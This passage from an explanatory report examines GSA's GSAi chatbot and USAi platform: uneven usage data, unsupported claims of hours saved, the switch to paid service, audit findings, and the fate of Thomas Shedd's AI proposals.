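- whether free trials could leave GSA dependent on a vendor.

They also wanted employees to help shape the tools, and gave the officials six days to reply.

USAi's privacy rules and choice of vendors address some of these concerns, and GSA asked its staff for feedback when it released GSAi. The effect on jobs still depends on what managers do with the time saved. Even with a better model, sharing a record is lawful only with consent or under one of the Privacy Act's exceptions, as the Login.gov exchange showed.

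Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that if AI widely replaced civil servants, executives would have "unilateral authority to instantaneously alter the behavior of the government". This objection grows stronger as models improve. USAi already works a little like this, because GSA writes its chatbot's standing instructions and could edit them to change the answers that employees get at many agencies at once.

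Voters elect a president to direct the civil service, and staff sometimes obstruct lawful policies. Defenders of a more responsive government can fairly point to both, and carrying out a lawful policy faster is usually good. But a civil servant can refuse or report an unlawful order, and one employee told Shedd in front of colleagues that his Login.gov idea was illegal. An AI system would flag an illegal order only if someone had set it up to do so, and the officials giving the order might control its settings.

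## What is known about its use and results?

By late 2026 GSA had figures on how many staff used AI and a rough claim about hours saved, but it had not shown that its chatbot saved money or improved anyone's work. This is partly because it first chose to measure adoption (who used the tool and how often) rather than time saved.

Most of an office can use a chatbot and save almost no time. Suppose an office has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and 70 of them each use a chatbot to draft two emails a week. If the chatbot saves ten minutes per email but correcting the draft takes seven, the office saves seven hours a week out of 4,000, or less than 0.2%. A tool used by only five employees would save the office 20 hours a week if it saved each of them four hours.

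### How GSA's staff used the chatbot

The best evidence on GSAi comes from its own logs. GSA studied the first five weeks after general release, from 21 March to 25 April 2025, and found that 3,959 employees, about 35% of the workforce, had used the chatbot at least once. About 2% of staff used it daily, 9% weekly and 24% less often. The median user sent six prompts, which would have saved one hour over the five weeks even if each prompt saved ten minutes.

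GSA also surveyed its employees, and 281 replied. Daily users made up 14% of respondents but only 2% of staff, so the results probably make the chatbot look better than a representative survey would. Even so, a third of respondents said inaccurate content kept them from using it more, and a third said the same of poor output quality. The most common complaint, from 52%, was that the chatbot was not part of the systems they already worked in. Users named time savings as the main benefit, but GSA did not measure how much time they saved.

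Of the 72 survey respondents who had never tried GSAi, 39 were using another AI tool. The other 33 avoided AI tools, most often because they did not think AI was useful for their work.

An anonymous employee who had used GSAi told *Wired* in March 2025 that it was "about as good as an intern". This is one person's opinion of the models available in early 2025, though it fits the survey's complaints about quality. USAi now offers Claude Opus 5 and GPT 6 Astra, which can carry out long, multi-step tasks and write and test whole programs.

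However, GSA's rules may have caused some of the employee's disappointment. Staff could not give the chatbot internal documents, and without them even a better model would have produced generic work.

GSA does not appear to have published a similar study of its logs since. Later figures come from officials' speeches and are hard to compare with the first ones. In July 2025 Ehikian told a conference that half of GSA's employees, on average, were using GSAi "every single day". FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi* noted that it was unclear how he got this number. For that to be true, daily use would have had to rise from about 230 people to more than 5,000 in roughly three months. It seems more likely that he was using a much looser measure or misspoke. He gave more useful examples of what staff did with the tool, which included writing descriptions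 of properties for sale, reviewing contracts and learning to program.

In June 2026 Lynch said about 70% of GSA's workforce regularly used AI, up from around 15% when the administration took office, Nextgov/FCW reported. Use has very probably grown a lot, since the tools improved and all staff gained access. But Lynch's figures cover AI in general, not only GSAi, and the article does not define "regularly".

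### The hours GSA says it has saved

Lynch said the 70% figure equated to about 400,000 hours freed by automation. Converting a usage rate into hours requires knowing how much time each person saved, and the coverage of his speech gives no method.

The chatbot may also account for little of Lynch's 400,000 hours. Ehikian had already credited GSA's automation systems with more than 300,000 hours in the first half of 2025. His main example was robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from one form to another, which GSA was using long before GSAi. If those systems kept running at the same rate, they could account for the entire total.

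FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* made a still larger claim, that AI was saving GSA almost a million hours. That total includes hours saved by dropping or simplifying tasks, as employees had suggested. In the remarks Nextgov/FCW quotes, Lynch credits the employees for those hours and does not mention AI.

GSA tracks some results that AI might eventually improve. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* reports that between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the time large federal agencies take to award a contract rose from 89 days to 122, and tenants' satisfaction with the management of GSA's buildings fell from 69.9% to 66.4%. These figures don't show that AI failed, because GSAi was available to all staff for only about half of fiscal 2025 and the job cuts could easily have outweighed any benefit. They do make it harder to believe that automation had already made up for the lost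 staff. GSA aims to cut the contracting time to 99 days in fiscal 2027, but if it succeeds, changes to the procurement rules may be a bigger reason than AI.

### How many agencies and people USAi reaches

Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* reported that 15 agencies were using USAi, according to the budget request GSA published on 3 April 2026, and that others were on a waiting list. By 11 June, Lynch put the number of agencies using it at more than 25.

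Reports conflict on how many more agencies Lynch planned to add by the end of the year. MeriTalk (2026) wrote that GSA would add 60 by the end of December, but Nextgov/FCW quotes Lynch as saying "another 16", and FEDmanager also gives 16. The two numbers sound alike when spoken, and 16 has better support. GSA does not seem to have released a later count, so it is unclear whether it met either target.

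An unrelated company with nearly the same name as the government's platform could also confuse the count. (US)AI is a Maryland firm that signed a OneGov contract with GSA in October 2026, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026).

The number of agencies that have joined USAi is a poor measure of how many people use it. A small commission counts the same as a department with tens of thousands of employees, and an agency may have given only one team access. GSA collects data on how many people use USAi at each agency but does not appear to have published a total.

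A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through OneGov, which made the products available to almost 3.4 million users. The 3.4 million figure, the largest in circulation, counts people with access, many of whom may never have opened the tools. It is also well above the number of civilian federal employees, which is a little over two million without the Postal Service, so it must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once.

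### From a free trial to a paid service

GSA said in its April budget request that it would charge for USAi from fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. At the start of September it updated its website to give the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". An agency pays GSA to run the platform and also covers what the model companies charge for the agency's usage. GSA did not answer when Will asked for details.

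A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that charging would let the agency improve the platform and meet growing demand without relying only on money from Congress. Charging also brings a risk, because TTS pays for some of its services from a fund that must by law recover all its costs, and it has struggled to do that in the past. USAi's money has so far come from a different source, which includes appropriations from Congress.

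Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued to customers in October that GSA does "most of the boring work" of buying and testing models, so each agency avoids months of procurement and security approval (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free*, 2026). Otherwise, he said, many agencies would run small pilots that solved the same problems in different ways.

This is a good argument for a small agency with few technologists. It is weaker for a large department that already has ChatGPT or Claude under its own contract, though USAi would still let that department compare several companies' models in one place. The article includes no figure for the time or money a typical customer saves.

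Whitman told a conference in May 2026 that usage data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, so agencies should pay for what they consume instead of buying the same licence for everyone (MeriTalk, 2026). GSA's new OneGov deal for ChatGPT, which runs through 2028, charges by consumption (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). This makes bills unpredictable, because software that calls a model through the API can make thousands of requests without anyone typing. Whitman warned that this spending "can get out of hand real quick" unless an agency controls it centrally.

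The fee could also produce better evidence of the platform's value than GSA has had so far. An agency that renews out of its own budget presumably thinks the platform is worth something, whereas joining a free trial commits an agency to very little. GSA has not yet said how many trial users stayed.

### Is it worth the money?

At the May conference, Whitman asked what the return would be on "giving everyone a chatbot" and answered that "fundamentally, we don't know". He said USAi had been free partly so that GSA could collect data to find out. FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that at another event that month he called the effect on efficiency and public services a "very open" question, although he believed "something is there".

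GSA is not alone in this. FedScoop cites a Deloitte survey of 1,850 executives in which only 6% could establish an AI project's return within a year. But agencies were already spending public money on these tools, and Whitman had said the public was owed an account of whether USAi was working. In February 2026 he promised a public report on the platform's first six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*. He also wanted a steering committee of participating agencies in place before GSA gave its overall assessment.

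GSA does not appear to have published that report by early December 2026. Its end-of-year review, *AI in Action* (2025), describes USAi and several internal uses of AI, including drafting summaries of market research, but gives no figures for users or savings. Whitman mentioned the 43-day government shutdown in 2025 and considered giving agencies more time to try the tools, either of which may help explain the delay.

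GSA also missed an easy chance to measure GSAi's effect on its own staff when it released the chatbot in stages. If it had chosen the early users at random, it could have compared their speed and accuracy with those of colleagues still waiting for access. No published study suggests that it made such a comparison.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two large public health insurance programmes, has similar doubts about usage figures. For months it had promoted the fact that roughly 80% of its staff used AI. In September 2026 its chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, questioned whether the number mattered, because it did not show whether AI was helping the people CMS serves. FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026) reports that he still tracks usage but now starts from the outcome he wants.

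Newbold's approach is sensible, but it is easy to choose an outcome that is also remote from the public. His example was a goal to use several cloud providers by the end of the fiscal year, which patients would probably never notice. He also worried that AI companies had revealed little about long-term prices. This matters because a tool may be worth buying at a steep discount but not at full price.

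### What auditors have examined

Neither GSA's inspector general nor the GAO seems to have audited the results of GSAi or USAi. The inspector general's office listed ten items between late August and mid-November 2026, and neither system appears in any of their titles.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, found that agencies were not regularly collecting and sharing what they had learned from buying AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reported that GSA was one of four agencies unprepared to share those lessons through a central repository, even though GSA had developed the repository. All four agreed to improve.

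The same audit found that the USAi team wrote clear contract terms on data ownership and tested AI products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. These are signs of careful buying, which makes good results more likely, but they do not show what the results were.

The inspector general has raised two broader concerns that affect GSA's AI work. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) warns that TTS, which runs USAi, "remains at risk of misspent taxpayer money" and worse service after its staff cuts. It also describes sensitive documents in GSA's Google Groups that every user at the agency could open. In October 2026 the office reported a similar exposure in GSA's Google Drive. Such mistakes matter more once an agency connects AI to its files, because an AI search tool could answer an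 innocent question with a wrongly shared document that the employee might never have found otherwise.

MeriTalk reported that the inspector general also planned to examine the closure of 18F in fiscal 2026, along with whether GSA measures OneGov's savings accurately. The savings audit would be particularly useful. GSA recorded $9 million in OneGov savings for fiscal 2025 and by June 2026 put the total since launch at $1.15 billion. GSA expects the pace may slow as agencies stop experimenting. A discount shows only that an agency paid less for software, which may still go unused.

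### What became of Shedd's proposals

Of Shedd's plans, the contracts database is the one GSA has come closest to building. GSA is merging several procurement systems into one platform, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*. The systems include SAM.gov, where companies register to do business with the government, and FPDS.gov, which holds records of contract awards. GSA is also pooling other agencies' purchasing data to help it negotiate prices, and has warned that poor data could undermine the effort.

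This would allow much of the analysis Shedd described. However, a record of who won a contract and for how much does not include the full contract, and GSA does not describe the new platform as storing full contracts for AI to read. In November 2026, the inspector general also called on GSA's buildings service to improve its oversight of electronic contract files.

GSA does not appear to have launched its own coding agent for every agency. In July 2025 Ehikian said GSA was looking at agents from outside companies. Agencies can now use USAi to test how well models write code, and their developers could build an agent on its API. Commercial agents have improved so much since Shedd's talk that it would now make little sense for GSA to build its own.

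There is no sign that GSA built the central repository of all federal data that *Wired*'s unnamed sources described. GSA's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 has twelve objectives, and the closest to such a repository is a shared data environment "at GSA" that covers the agency's own information.

The plan to connect Login.gov to Social Security also seems to have made no further public progress. The budget request mentions stronger fraud checks and an AI-powered live chat for Login.gov, but its summary of the service doesn't mention the connection. GSA has added AI to the identity checks. David Shive, one of its senior technology officials, said in June 2026 that the rate of effective checks had "gone way up", but he gave no numbers.

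### Shedd after the changes of leadership

Shedd's influence at GSA was shrinking by the summer of 2025. In July, after falling out with Musk, Trump placed Michael Rigas, a veteran of his first administration, above Ehikian. The White House also sent nine officials to the agency. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Purging Elon Musk’s Mark on Government*, Politico saw this as an attempt to dilute the influence of Musk's associates, including Shedd.

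Shedd had a second job as acting head of technology at the Labor Department, which he lost in August after about five months (Nextgov/FCW, *Thomas Shedd departs as Labor CIO*, 2025). The following month, Ehikian told staff in an email that he was leaving GSA (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA deputy Stephen Ehikian to depart post*, 2025). Josh Gruenbaum, another early appointee, who ran the agency's purchasing arm, followed in 2026 (Federal News Network, *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner*, 2026).

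Barbaccia took over TTS from Shedd in February 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal CIO tapped for dual-hatted role at GSA* (2026) reported that Shedd had by then cut its staff by about 70%, to 312 people. In announcing the change, GSA credited Shedd with expanding Login.gov, cleaning up SAM.gov and cutting costs. It did not mention AI, although TTS had helped launch USAi under him.

Barbaccia has urged agencies to buy standard technology instead of building their own. That could have hurt USAi, which GSA built in-house, but GSA listed it among its four key technology programmes in the budget request two months later. Shedd became an adviser on fraud prevention, and GSA does not appear to have announced a change in his position since.
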